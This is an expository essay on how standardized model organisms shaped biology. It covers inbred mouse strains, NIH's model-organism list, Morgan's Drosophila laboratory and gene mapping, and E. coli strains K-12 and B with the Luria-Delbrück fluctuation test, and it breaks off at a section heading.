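# Standardized model organisms in biology and how they narrowed and enabled research

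## What a model organism is and how it can open or close a question

A model organism is a non-human species that a large community of biologists studies in depth, hoping that what they learn will also hold for other species. Four of the best known are the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the house mouse, *Mus musculus*. Biologists have about nine million species to choose from, according to an estimate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Yet *From few to many* (Nery, Daros and colleagues, 2026) describes these four and a small weed called thale cress as the foundation of modern genetics. Concentrating on so few species let laboratories pool their work, but it left most other species with few people studying them.

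### Strains, mutants and inbred lines

Every organism inherits genes, which are stretches of DNA that influence its traits. Its full set of DNA is its genome. In animals, a species is roughly a population whose members can breed with one another. Members of a species have largely the same genes but carry different versions of many of them. A mutation is a change in the DNA, and a mutant is an individual that carries one, such as a fly with white eyes instead of the usual red. A strain is a named line within a species that laboratories keep breeding and share with one another.

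The members of an inbred strain are almost identical genetically, and for most purposes researchers can treat them as identical. A mouse has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the two may differ. When a brother mates with a sister, their young have a good chance of inheriting the same ancestral copy from both parents. With repeated brother-sister mating, the proportion of genes with two differing copies drops by about a fifth each generation, so after twenty generations it is roughly one per cent of what it was at the start. *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Mouse and Rat Strains* (2024), from the International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice, requires at least twenty consecutive generations of brother-sister mating for an inbred strain, with all the animals descending from a single pair.

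Genetic uniformity helps even in a simple experiment. Suppose a researcher gives a drug to twenty mice, leaves twenty others untreated, and finds that the treated ones live longer. If the forty animals differ in their genes, the treated group may have happened to contain more of the hardy ones. If all forty come from one inbred strain, that explanation is much less likely, and the researcher can concentrate on the drug and the conditions in which the mice lived. Researchers can isolate the effect of a gene in the same way, by comparing ordinary members of a strain with members that differ by a single mutation, which is then the most likely cause of any difference. A shared strain also helps laboratories check one another's results. Silver's textbook *Mouse Genetics* points out that genetic variability then no longer complicates a comparison between results from Japan, Canada and Germany.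 The animals' surroundings must also match for such comparisons to work, so laboratories standardize cages, food and handling too.

A result from one inbred strain applies to one genetic make-up and may not hold for others. Taylor's *A database of genetic differences among lab mice* describes a case well known to mouse geneticists, in which C57BL/6J mice with a certain mutation in the gene *Apc* develop polyps in the colon, while AKR/J mice with the same mutation have almost no ill effects. A laboratory that kept only AKR/J would have had little reason to connect the gene with bowel disease. An inbred strain may also be atypical. All C3H/HeJ mice, for example, carry a mutation that makes the retina degenerate, according to *Nomenclature of Inbred Mice*, a guide from The Jackson Laboratory, a major supplier of research mice. Strains also slowly become less uniform as new mutations arise, and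 colonies that different laboratories keep apart for long enough become distinct substrains.

### Experimental organisms and model organisms

Any organism that scientists study in a laboratory is an experimental organism. Model organisms are a subset that differ from the rest in how much researchers try to do with them. The philosophers of science Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), use the dog as an example from the wider class. Dogs are awkward for genetics because they take a long time to produce a new generation and have a relatively large genome, but they work well for research on behaviour or disease. A researcher who picks the dog for such work needs it to suit only that problem.

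*C. elegans* is a model organism in the stricter sense. Geneticists, embryologists and physiologists all work on the same worm, try to fit their findings into an account of the whole animal, and expect those findings to apply far beyond worms. Ankeny and Leonelli call this breadth representational scope. To make that possible, worm researchers developed a standard strain, which they call the "wild type" even though it was produced in the laboratory. They also built shared databases, and stock centres that keep strains and send them out.

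Scholars disagree about which species count as model organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the term to any organism that scientists use to model something else, and grades the cases from minimal to complex. Ankeny and Leonelli would exclude planarian flatworms and the axolotl, a salamander, although many biologists study both. The share of research done on model organisms therefore depends on which species get the name. A species' status can also change. Martín-Villuendas (2026), in *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms*, points out that scientists may first choose a species for one local problem and later turn it into a model organism, once a community with common tools has formed around it.

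### How the label became official

Biologists used the phrase "model organism" only occasionally before the 1990s. It spread with the Human Genome Project (1990–2003), the international effort to read all of human DNA. Different writers say the US government made the label official in 1990, 1999 or 2000, and a relevant event did happen in each of those years.

In April 1990 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and the Department of Energy published *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), a five-year plan for the Human Genome Project that had a heading for model organisms. The agencies wanted a genetic map of the mouse and about 20 million letters of DNA sequence from a variety of other species, partly to practice new sequencing methods and partly because they thought comparison was necessary for understanding how the human genome works.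 By January 1991 NIH's genome centre was funding work on the worm, yeast, *E. coli*, the mouse and a very small bacterium, *Mycoplasma capricolum*, as Human Genome News reported in *NCHGR Conducts Model Organism Studies* (1991). Short genomes were part of the attraction. *E. coli* has about 5 million letters and the worm about 100 million, compared with about 3 billion in humans.

In 1999, several research communities were asking NIH for expensive genomic resources. That February, NIH brought about 80 scientists to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to discuss priorities among non-mammals. *Non-Mammalian Models Workshop*, the co-chairs' summary (Kucherlapati and Valle 1999), lists five "major" organisms: yeast, the worm, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and the frog *Xenopus*. The criteria were the organism's place in the evolutionary tree, its experimental history, the number of people working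 on it and its contribution to biomedical knowledge. Three of these four criteria favor species that people had already studied. The co-chairs acknowledged that this handful did not begin to cover the diversity of animal life, and the meeting also heard presentations on nine further organisms, among them the chicken, the sea urchin and the sea slug *Aplysia*.

Ankeny and Leonelli date NIH's recognition of model organisms to 1999, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the formal designation to 2000. The encyclopedia lists eight organisms at first: the mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, frog, roundworm, budding yeast and a social amoeba. NIH added thale cress a year later and, by 2007, the chicken, the water flea, fission yeast and the mould *Neurospora*. The total is thirteen species in both accounts and in a January 2009 copy of NIH's web page *Model Organisms for Biomedical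 Research*.

*E. coli* does not appear on that page, although Human Genome News had described it in 1991 as the most frequently studied model organism for many decades. A species could be missing from the list even though biologists still used it as a model. The page was only a directory with links to reports, funding opportunities and a process for considering support, and it allowed for pages on other organisms to be added later. But biologists soon proposed other species for the label, and Ankeny and Leonelli argue that people came to use it to prescribe what biologists should work on as well as to describe what they did.

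### Opening a question

A choice of organism opens a question when it lets researchers study something they could not study before, or could study only with far more effort. The standard example is the worm *C. elegans*. Cells in a developing animal often die on schedule. Researchers identified the genes that regulate this programmed cell death in the worm, then found corresponding genes in other animals, including humans. The starting question does not have to be medical. Kucherlapati and Valle mention work in *E. coli* and yeast on how cells repair mismatched bases in their DNA, which later explained why some families are prone to cancer.

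Stories of this kind show that a discovery came from a particular organism, but it is harder to tell whether the discovery depended on that organism. Biologists might have found the cell-death genes in another animal a few years later, or the search might have taken decades. People also tend to write histories of the organisms that proved useful, so these histories are a biased sample. Anyone arguing that an organism opened a question therefore has to explain what the organism or its research community made easier, and why the alternatives available at the time would not have done as well.

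### Three ways of closing one

A question closes when a choice of organism leaves it unstudied. This can happen through neglect, even when researchers have an animal well suited to the problem. For years, for example, laboratories kept mice under highly controlled conditions, though they could have re-exposed them to microbes all along. Some researchers now do this, hoping the results will apply better to patients.

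Claims of neglect are hard to assess because researchers leave most possible questions unstudied, often for good reason. Martín-Villuendas argues that reliance on model organisms has led biologists to neglect a form of inheritance in which parents affect their offspring by routes outside the egg and sperm. Sceptics, according to Martín-Villuendas, doubt this form of inheritance because it lacks experimental evidence. The lack of evidence may be a result of the neglect, or it may be a good reason to study something else.

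Sometimes the organism lacks the phenomenon. Many plants and some animals are polyploid, meaning they have more than two full sets of chromosomes, but Nery and colleagues note that polyploidy is rare among model organisms apart from thale cress. They suspect that fast breeding, a simple genome and tolerance of inbreeding, which make a species convenient to keep, also make it unusual. In other cases the species has the phenomenon, but laboratory breeding has hidden it. The geneticist Gary Churchill told The Scientist for *What lab mice are made of* that parts of chromosome 10 containing genes implicated in lifespan are identical across laboratory strains of mice. Researchers therefore can't use those strains to test what different versions of the genes do.

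A question can also close because people and money leave the species in which biologists would have to study it. Neuroethologists investigate how nervous systems produce animals' natural behaviour. According to Zupanc and Rössler (2022), in *Government funding of research beyond biomedicine*, they found it increasingly difficult to win NIH grants for basic research after the agency turned to a few listed species. Evan Balaban, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation whom Zupanc and Rössler interviewed, agreed that the list was an important factor but added that NIH had also begun to favour questions more closely related to human disease. Both changes made grants harder to win and came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

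These mechanisms call for different remedies. Researchers can take up a neglected question right away with the animals they already have. If the organism doesn't show the phenomenon, they need another strain or species. If a field has lost its researchers, a new species will not help much until somebody pays for positions and training.

### Kinds of evidence

Archives are the best place to look for questions that researchers neglected. Letters, notebooks and grant applications can show what researchers considered and then dropped, which published papers seldom do. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that a paper typically presents a line of reasoning and its conclusions but leaves out much of the process behind them. However, a historian usually studies one laboratory or community at a time, and cannot test what would have happened with a different animal.

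Philosophers examine how biologists generalize from one species to another. They ask what would have to be true for a finding in flies to hold in people, and whether the scientists had good reason to believe it. They can show that an inference is weak, but finding out how often biologists rely on it requires a survey of their research.

Counts of papers and grants cover whole fields over decades, so they are the natural way to check whether a field has lost people and money. For instance, Farris's *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* (2020) compared US neuroethology grants for genetic model species with grants for other animals. However, a falling count does not show what caused the decline, and questions that nobody asked do not appear in counts of papers.

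Causes are easier to identify in a natural experiment, where an outside event changes access to an organism for one group of researchers but not for another. If the two groups followed similar trends before the event and diverged afterward, the change in access is the likely reason. Such events are uncommon, and a result from one concerns a particular organism and period.

Biologists can repeat an experiment in a second strain or species to test directly whether the original organism lacks or hides a phenomenon, as they did with the *Apc* mutation. If the result changes, they have found a limit to the original claim, and if it holds, they have grounds to extend the claim, but only in proportion to how different the second organism was. For example, agreement between two inbred strains of mice is weak evidence about wild mice and weaker evidence about people.

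## The fruit fly: how Morgan's laboratory built a standard animal

In the 1910s and 1920s the biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan and a few students, working mostly at Columbia University in New York, turned a wild insect into a laboratory instrument. The historian Robert Kohler reconstructed how they did it, largely from their letters, in *Lords of the Fly* (1994). He summarized the book in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (1999) and returned to it in *Lords of the Fly Revisited* (2022). Kohler argues that the group standardized the fly because gene-mapping experiments could not work with a variable animal. Mapping also drew the group away from evolution and embryos, the subjects Morgan had cared about most.

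### From student projects to the white-eyed fly

Around 1900 the entomologist Charles Woodworth bred *Drosophila melanogaster* at Harvard and suggested it to the geneticist William Castle. Another entomologist, Frank Lutz, later introduced it to Morgan, according to the review *Drosophila melanogaster*. Kohler thinks teaching first brought the fly into laboratories. Students needed live material during the winter, and fruit flies were easy to collect in autumn, stayed active indoors and cost almost nothing to replace when a beginner killed a culture. Biologists thought little of the fly as a research animal because it was associated with students.

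Geneticists usually say that Morgan chose the fly because it suited the study of heredity. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard (2022), in *Developmental genetics with model organisms*, write that Morgan took up flies to study heredity because they bred easily in milk bottles, ate bananas and produced a new generation every 10 to 14 days. Kohler agrees that the fly had such advantages but denies that Morgan took it up for genetics. In Kohler's account, Morgan was testing the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries's idea that a species sometimes enters a "mutating period" and varies far more than usual. Morgan bred flies under intense selection to provoke such a period, and in January 1910, after about two years, complained to a colleague that nothing had happened. This experiment also needed a cheap animal that bred fast, so the two accounts overlap, but they differ on what Morgan was trying to find out.

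Over the next few months Morgan noticed several mutants, including a male with white eyes. When he mated it with red-eyed females, almost all the offspring had red eyes. White eyes came back in the next generation, but only in males. Chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell that carry its genes, explain this pattern. A female fly has two X chromosomes and a male has one, so if the eye-color gene is on the X, a male needs only one white-eye copy to have white eyes, while a female needs two. Morgan had doubted that chromosomes carried genes, and this result changed his mind.

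Other laboratories kept the same fly, and Kohler points to the size of Morgan's experiments to explain why the mutants turned up at Columbia. Visible mutations appear in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, and some of Morgan's early crosses required him to inspect more than a hundred thousand. Castle's experiments at Harvard were probably large enough too, but he wanted to know whether inbreeding made flies less fertile, so he saved time by counting pupae and did not look closely at large numbers of adults. This comparison is good evidence that finding mutants required someone to look closely at the flies, in addition to a fertile animal.

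### Mapping genes by counting flies

When a female fly makes eggs, the two chromosomes of a pair line up and swap stretches, a process called crossing over. In 1911 Morgan proposed that crossing over would separate genes more often if they were far apart on a chromosome than if they were close together. Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in the laboratory, realized that these frequencies could be used to measure the distances between genes. According to Caltech's *The First Genetic-Linkage Map*, he skipped his homework that night to try it and showed Morgan a map the next morning. He published the finished version in 1913 as *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*.

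ROTEL's *Calculating map distances with a dihybrid testcross* works through one of his crosses, which involved white eyes and miniature wings. He bred females that carried both mutations on one X chromosome and neither on the other, then mated them with white-eyed, miniature-winged males. Without crossing over, every offspring would have had both mutant traits or neither. Of the 1,249 offspring, 395 had neither and 382 had both, but 225 had only white eyes and 247 had only miniature wings. Those 472 recombinants made up 38 per cent of the total. Pooling this cross with others gave him 1,643 recombinants among 4,749 flies, or 34.6 per cent. He defined one per cent recombination as one unit of distance.

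Sturtevant worked with six factors but only five positions, because two of the eye-colour factors never separated. He built the map mainly from the shorter distances:

| Pair of genes | Recombinants |
|---|---|
| Yellow body and white eyes | 1.0% |
| White eyes and vermilion eyes | 29.7% |
| Vermilion eyes and miniature wings | 3.0% |
| Vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings | 26.9% |

Sturtevant worked out the order of the genes by comparing the distances between pairs. Vermilion is 29.7 units from white, and miniature is 3.0 units from vermilion. If miniature lay between the other two, it would be about 27 units from white, and if it lay beyond vermilion, about 33. The direct count was 34.6, which favours placing miniature beyond vermilion. Repeating this reasoning, he put yellow at 0, white at 1.0, vermilion at 30.7, miniature at 33.7 and rudimentary at 57.6.

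Adding up short map distances overestimates recombination between genes that are far apart. The sum for yellow and rudimentary is 57.6 units, but when Sturtevant counted recombinants between them directly, he found slightly under 38 per cent. A chromosome can cross over twice between two genes, and the second exchange restores the original combination at the two ends, so the count misses both exchanges. Only an odd number of crossovers between two genes produces a recombinant. If crossovers fall at random with an average of *d* between the genes, the recombinant fraction is ½(1 − e^(−2*d*)), which is close to *d* when *d* is small and never exceeds one half. J. B. S. Haldane published this formula in 1919. For *d* = 0.576 it gives about 34 per cent, much nearer to Sturtevant's count than 57.6.

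Part of the remaining gap may come from interference, the tendency of one crossover to make another nearby less likely. Sturtevant saw a hint of this. The review *Genetic Interference* reports that among eggs with no crossover between white and miniature, one in 69 had a crossover between yellow and white, compared with one in 441 among eggs that did. Chance could easily have produced that difference, but later experiments confirmed the effect.

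### The breeder reactor

Kohler calls the fly a breeder reactor, after the nuclear reactors that make more fuel than they burn, because each mapping experiment produced more material for further mapping than it used up. Estimates of the distance between genes become more precise as more flies are counted, so the group bred flies in huge numbers. Among so many flies there were always new mutants, and mapping each one took more crosses and more flies.

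Before 1912, Morgan sorted mutants by organ, such as eye or bristle, and wrote a kind of chemical formula for each, listing the factors present or absent. A new mutant might force the group to revise all the existing formulas, while on a map it filled a gap. In early 1911 Morgan wrote in a letter of a "deluge" of mutants, and in another, in January 1912, he was "head over ears in my flies". Sturtevant and another student, Calvin Bridges, began the systematic mapping project that May, and the laboratory gave up most of its other animals.

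### Building a fly that gave clean results

Wild flies were poor material for measurements of this kind. They carried modifier genes, which alter the effects of other genes, and hidden lethal mutations, which kill any fly that inherits two copies. Crosses often produced offspring in the wrong proportions, and flies of the same species from different places gave different results. Food, temperature and moisture also affected the results. Since many biologists distrusted mapping, results that held only at Columbia would have confirmed their suspicions.

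Bridges, Sturtevant and Hermann Muller, a third student, first tried publishing correction factors, which satisfied no one. They then settled on one food, one kind of culture bottle and fixed procedures for crosses. This removed much of the variation, but not the inherited part. The lasting solution was to rebuild the chromosomes through repeated crossing. The group replaced stretches that carried interfering genes with cleaner stretches from other stocks, until a single chromosome might contain pieces from many flies. Bridges did most of this work over about ten years.

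Geneticists also preferred mutants that were healthy and easy to recognize. In the white–miniature cross, the two original combinations should be equally common, and Sturtevant's counts of 395 and 382 were close. A mutation that killed many of its carriers would have made these counts unequal and distorted the distance, and one that was hard to see would have led to miscounts. Geneticists had to control the stock too, because genes partly control crossing over. Detlefsen and Roberts selectively bred flies for how often crossing over occurred and reported conspicuous effects, so two stocks could give different distances between the same pair of genes.

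Kohler describes the finished stocks as chromosomes put together to give results that fitted Mendelian theory. If geneticists discard flies that disagree with a theory, the remaining flies will agree with it, so the group's maps need an independent check, which modern molecular data provide. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* compared early map positions on the X chromosome with the positions of the same genes in the DNA sequence. The relationship was almost perfectly linear, with an r² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The paper suggests that the early maps were so regular because the flies apparently shared one genetic background, while later workers crossed lines that differed unevenly along the chromosome. Standardizing the fly evidently made the map more accurate, but it also removed the natural variation that a student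 of evolution would have wanted to examine.

### Free exchange

The group had unusual social rules, which Kohler calls a moral economy. He takes the phrase from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it for the sense of fairness behind eighteenth-century food riots. At Columbia, everyone in the group could use the common collection of mutants and work on any problem. Credit went to the person who made an idea work in an experiment, even if a colleague had suggested it. This rule suited Bridges and Sturtevant, who worked steadily. Muller, who had ideas quickly but preferred experiments that took years, came to believe that Morgan had devised it to deprive him of recognition.

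From the beginning the group also sent free mutants, including unpublished ones, to qualified researchers elsewhere. Recipients had to send stocks in return if asked and say what experiments they planned. They could reserve a problem for a while, but they had to share their tools. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier used one of Bridges's special stocks without asking, others wondered whether they could trust him with more. When Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a problem that both he and they had started on, Sturtevant replied sharply that nobody had copyright on a problem.

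Kohler attributes this generosity mainly to abundance. With more mutants than anyone could study, a laboratory lost little by giving them away and gained helpers, converts and early news of other people's results. Morgan said much the same in a 1917 letter: "Drosophila is like the air we breathe—there is enough for all." Kohler finds secrecy in races that only one person can win, such as those to isolate a vitamin. The comparison is suggestive, but abundance was not the only difference. A grant from the Carnegie Institution kept Morgan and his students together for about thirty years, they had no comparable rivals for almost twenty-five years, and American biologists of the period already admired mutual aid.

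Free exchange made the fly much easier to adopt than its competitors. A newcomer to fly genetics received mutants and detailed advice by post. Julian Huxley hoped that the crustacean *Gammarus* would become a British *Drosophila*, and some of Morgan's American opponents had similar hopes for planarian flatworms, but nobody could offer newcomers a comparable collection. Exchange also favoured mapping over other kinds of genetics, because the stocks were built for it.

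Dedicated stock centres gradually took over part of this work. In the 1930s the group's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Morgan had moved in 1928, kept nearly 600 stocks and employed a curator. In the 1950s it became the first to receive money from the US National Science Foundation specifically for keeping them. The main centre today, in Bloomington, Indiana, has more than 70,000 stocks. Biologists still cannot reliably freeze flies for later use, so about 55 stock keepers, most part-time, move the Bloomington flies to fresh food every two weeks.

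These collections depend on continuous funding. A centre in Ohio closed in 1997 after losing its federal grant, and Europe's only publicly funded centre, at Umeå in Sweden, closed four years later. Other species of *Drosophila* are harder to maintain than the standard one. The US centre for them keeps about 300 species and lists eleven food recipes, some with cactus. In the 1990s customers complained that it had sent them the wrong flies, and it survived only after moving to new management in Arizona. Researchers who want unusual flies therefore depend on a smaller and less secure service.

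### Evolution and wild flies

Morgan's original experiment ended after the mutants appeared, but little was lost. Later geneticists traced most of the sudden "mutations" that de Vries had seen in evening primroses to peculiar arrangements of the plant's chromosomes, and the idea of mutating periods faded. A more serious loss was the study of how much genetic variation wild populations contain and how it changes, which researchers could not carry out with stocks from which Bridges had removed the variation.

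Theodosius Dobzhansky, who came from the Soviet Union in 1927 to work with Morgan, took up this question in the 1930s. He collected *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a wild species found across western North America, and examined its inversions, which are stretches of chromosome that have flipped end to end. Fly larvae have giant chromosomes with visible bands in their salivary glands, so an inversion appears under the microscope as a reversed sequence of bands.

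Inversions can reveal ancestry. Suppose three flies have the band orders ABCDEF, ADCBEF and ADCFEB. Reversing BCD turns the first order into the second, and reversing BEF turns the second into the third. No single reversal turns the first into the third, so the second must be the intermediate. Dobzhansky used such comparisons to draw family trees of wild chromosomes. He also found that the proportions of different inversions changed with the seasons, which suggested that natural selection could act within months.

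At most, the choice of the standard fly delayed this work. Sergei Chetverikov's group in Moscow had already found many hidden mutations in wild *D. melanogaster* in the 1920s, so the standard species would have been suitable. Sturtevant had crossed *D. melanogaster* with a closely related species around 1920. The delay in the American group was mostly due to neglect and partly technical, because geneticists did not begin to use the giant chromosomes for mapping until 1933. Dobzhansky then used twenty years of fly genetics to interpret what he saw.

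### Beadle's change of organism

George Beadle wanted to know what genes do chemically. In 1935 he and Boris Ephrussi began transplanting eye discs, the small pieces of tissue that develop into a fly's eyes, from one larva to another. Flies with the vermilion or cinnabar mutation lack the brown pigment of normal eyes. In a normal host, a disc with either mutation developed the normal colour, so the host must have supplied something the disc could not make.

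When Beadle and Ephrussi transplanted a vermilion disc into a cinnabar host, the disc became normal, but a cinnabar disc in a vermilion host did not. They concluded that the body makes one substance and then converts it into a second. The vermilion mutation blocks the first step, and the cinnabar mutation blocks the conversion. A cinnabar host can therefore supply the first substance to a vermilion disc, which converts it into the second, but a vermilion host has neither substance to supply.

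Identifying the substances was much harder. Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum spent years on the problem with tiny quantities of material, and a German group identified the first substance before them, in 1940. Beadle then worked in the opposite direction, starting with chemical steps biochemists already understood and looking for mutations that blocked them. The bread mould *Neurospora* suited this plan because it grows on sugar, salts and a single vitamin, biotin, and makes everything else it needs. It also has one set of chromosomes for most of its life, so no second copy of a gene can mask a mutation.

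Beadle and Tatum irradiated the mould and grew its offspring on a rich medium, then moved samples to the minimal one. When a sample stopped growing, they added nutrients one at a time until it recovered. In 1941 they reported mutants that were each unable to make a particular nutrient, such as vitamin B6. Such experiments led to the idea that each gene controls one enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction.

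The fly transplants had shown that genes control successive chemical steps, but the chemistry itself was hard to study in the fly. This held Beadle back for only about six years because he was free to change species and could take the methods of fly genetics with him. In a project summary for the National Science Foundation, Kohler treated both Beadle and Dobzhansky as inventors of new modes of practice. Beadle's case suggests that commitment to a standard organism does little harm when researchers can easily switch to another. A geneticist without his reputation or money might have found switching harder.

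### The return of the embryo

Morgan had trained as an embryologist. All the cells of an embryo inherit essentially the same genes, yet some become muscle and others nerve, and a map of the genes does not explain why. Many biologists thought the fly group had lost more than it gained by giving up this problem. Embryologists kept studying development in sea urchins, frogs and newts, but few people used mutations to find the genes that direct it.

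The fly made such work awkward. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard explain that its eggs are opaque and that fly genetics was mainly the genetics of the adult. As early as 1915, however, Bridges had found *bithorax*, a mutation that turns the small balancing organs behind a fly's wings into something like a second pair of wings, and other researchers described a few defects in embryos. But no one had searched systematically for the genes that lay out the embryo's body.

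Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, working in Heidelberg, screened flies for mutations that disrupt the development of the embryo. They gave male flies a chemical that causes mutations and bred separate families from their descendants, in which a quarter of the embryos would inherit two copies of a new mutation. Many of these embryos died before hatching but had already formed the skin of a larva, with rows of tiny hooks that mark the segments of the body, so the researchers could see which parts were missing. In 1980 they reported 15 genes that affect segmentation. Mutations in some of these genes removed several neighbouring segments, mutations in others removed parts of every second segment, and mutations in a third group caused the same defect in each segment. The full set of screens for genes active in the embryo itself produced 600 mutants in 120 genes.

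Some of these genes belong to signalling systems that also shape vertebrate embryos, so the results were important well beyond fly research. The work depended on tools that earlier fly geneticists had made, such as balancer chromosomes, which contain several inversions. A mutation that kills every embryo with two copies would soon vanish from an ordinary stock. Balancers prevent this by blocking crossing over and keeping one copy of the lethal mutation in each surviving fly.

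The systematic study of genes in the fly embryo was thus delayed by decades. Neglect probably explains part of the delay, since Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, and the hooks on a larva's skin were visible under an ordinary microscope. But a search in the 1940s would have been slower, and biologists could not then have isolated the genes to learn what proteins they encoded. Gene cloning became available in the early 1980s, just as the screens were producing their mutants.

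Success with the fly then made other insects less attractive. Researchers had first described developmental gradients, in which the amount of a substance indicates a cell's position, in the leafhopper *Euscelis*, whose eggs are easier to manipulate. According to Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, neither it nor any other insect could match the fly for genetic research. Yet the fly's development turned out to be unusual in some respects, and *bicoid*, a gene that helps establish its head and thorax, may be unique to flies and their relatives. Biologists had to go back to other insects, such as the flour beetle *Tribolium*, to find out which features were general.

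### How much did practice explain?

Kohler insists that neither the fly's biology nor laboratory culture determined events alone. But an anonymous and otherwise admiring reviewer, in Disputed Science's *Review of "Lords of the Fly" by Robert E. Kohler* (2008), thinks he sometimes gives material practice too much weight. Kohler called material practice the "controlling factor" in the rapid growth of Dobzhansky's project. The reviewer replies that the theoretical discovery that inversions could reveal ancestry seems to have been just as important.

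Morgan's 1911 proposal that linked genes separate according to the distance between them, and Sturtevant's first map, drawn from data already in the laboratory, both came before the large mapping project of 1912. This order of events also complicates Kohler's argument that the growing number of mutants forced the group to change how it handled data, and that the ideas of genes, maps and crossing over arose as a result. Kohler is right that practice mattered, because the mutants had to exist before anyone could notice that some traits were inherited together. But the idea of a map gave the group a reason to breed so many more flies.

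Kohler also suggests that other approaches to heredity would probably not have produced a standard organism, but biologists had reasons besides gene mapping to want uniform animals. Clarence Little began inbreeding mice at Harvard in 1909, before any gene map existed, and the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia was already trying to standardize the rat. Mapping better explains why the standard fly took the form it did, with chromosomes assembled piece by piece so that its offspring would appear in the expected proportions.

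## E. coli and its viruses: what agreement on a few strains revealed and hid

Morgan's group spent years building its standard fly, but the standard strains of *E. coli* came from existing collections. Two of them, K-12 and B, have dominated bacterial genetics since the 1940s. K-12 spread because a biochemist happened to have it, and B because a group of researchers agreed to share it. K-12 could exchange genes and carried a dormant virus, traits that researchers would have had trouble discovering in bacteria if they had worked only with B and its usual viruses.

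### How K-12 and B reached the laboratory

Biologists had good reasons for choosing *E. coli*. According to Discover's *Why E. coli?*, Edward Tatum, Beadle's partner in the work on the mould *Neurospora*, wanted a safe, fast-growing microbe that made many of its own amino acids. He could repeat the *Neurospora* experiments in such a microbe.

The choice of strain owed much more to chance. Clifton (1950), a bacteriologist at Stanford University, explained in a letter that a Dr. Blair had isolated K-12 in the autumn of 1922 from the stool of a patient recovering from diphtheria. Stanford kept it as its typical *E. coli*. Lederberg (1987) recalls in *Genetic Recombination in Bacteria* that Tatum, then at Stanford, took K-12 from the stock collection because he needed an enzyme for his research on *Neurospora*, so K-12 was already in his laboratory when he decided to make bacterial mutants. Lab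 News' *E. coli K-12 turns 100 this year* (2022) reports that in 1944 he and a colleague, C. H. Gray, described two mutants they had made with X-rays, one needing the vitamin biotin and the other the amino acid threonine. In a later letter, Clifton (1951) mentioned that Stanford had 25 or more strains of *E. coli*, most of them about twenty years old, so Tatum could easily have started with a different one.

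Strain B came to the United States as researchers passed it to one another. Daegelen, Studier and colleagues (2009), in *Tracing ancestors and relatives of Escherichia coli B*, trace it to a strain from the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Félix d'Herelle was using that strain by 1918 to study bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. It apparently went to three more researchers before reaching the Italian biologist Salvador Luria in about 1941. Luria and the physicist Max Delbrück first called it B in a 1942 paper.

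### Counting resistant bacteria

When phages attack a cloudy culture of bacteria, the cells burst and the liquid clears within hours. It often turns cloudy again as a few resistant cells multiply. D'Herelle thought the phages made these cells resistant. Others thought the cells were mutants that had been there all along, and that the phages had merely killed their competitors.

Luria and Delbrück realized that the two explanations for virus resistance predicted different amounts of variation between cultures (*Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, 1943). If each cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant when it meets the virus, similar cultures should contain similar numbers of resistant cells. If resistance comes from mutations that happened before the cells met the virus, the number depends on when those mutations happened. A mutant that arises eight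 divisions before the end of growth leaves 2⁸, or 256, resistant cells, while one that arises at the last division leaves only itself. Most cultures should therefore have few resistant cells, and a few should have many.

In one experiment Luria and Delbrück started 87 small cultures of strain B, each from a few hundred cells at most, and let each grow to about 240 million. They then spread every culture on a plate covered with phage and counted the colonies that survived:

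| Resistant cells in the culture | Number of cultures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2–10 | 17 |
| 11–50 | 13 |
| 51–200 | 7 |
| 201–500 | 4 |

The cultures averaged 28.6 resistant cells each. If the virus had caused resistance at random, the variance, a measure of spread, would have been about the same as the average, but it was 6,431. Fewer than one culture in a trillion would have had no resistant cells, yet a third of them had none. Luria and Delbrück ruled out careless counting by taking ten samples from a single culture. These averaged 16.7 resistant cells with a variance of 15, as expected from random sampling.

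Luria and Delbrück also used the empty cultures to calculate a mutation rate. If mutations happen at random, with an average of *m* per culture, the share of cultures with no mutation is e^(−*m*). Here the share was 29/87, or one third, so *m* is ln 3, or about 1.10. They divided this by the 2.4 × 10⁸ cells in a culture and multiplied by ln 2, because their unit of time was longer than one division. The result was 0.32 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per cell per division, or about one in 300 million, which is too rare to measure by inspecting flies.

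This calculation treats a culture with 400 resistant cells the same as a culture with one. When Luria and Delbrück used the average number of resistant cells instead, they got a rate about five times as high. They traced the difference to an excess of early mutations, and suggested that actively growing cells might mutate more often. Researchers still use the method based on cultures with no resistant cells, both in *E. coli* and in other bacteria. For example, *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages* applies it to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with 90 tiny wells in place of separate cultures.

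Luria and Delbrück were also lucky in their strain. Many bacteria can acquire immunity to a virus and pass it on through a system now known as CRISPR, which stores a piece of the virus's DNA in the bacterial chromosome and uses it to recognize and destroy the same virus later. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, point out that strain B had no working version, although about half of bacteria are thought to have such a system. With another strain, the results might have been harder to interpret. Luria and Delbrück claimed only that mutation explained resistance "in our case", and it would have been wrong to conclude from their experiment that no bacteria acquire immunity.

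### The phage treaty

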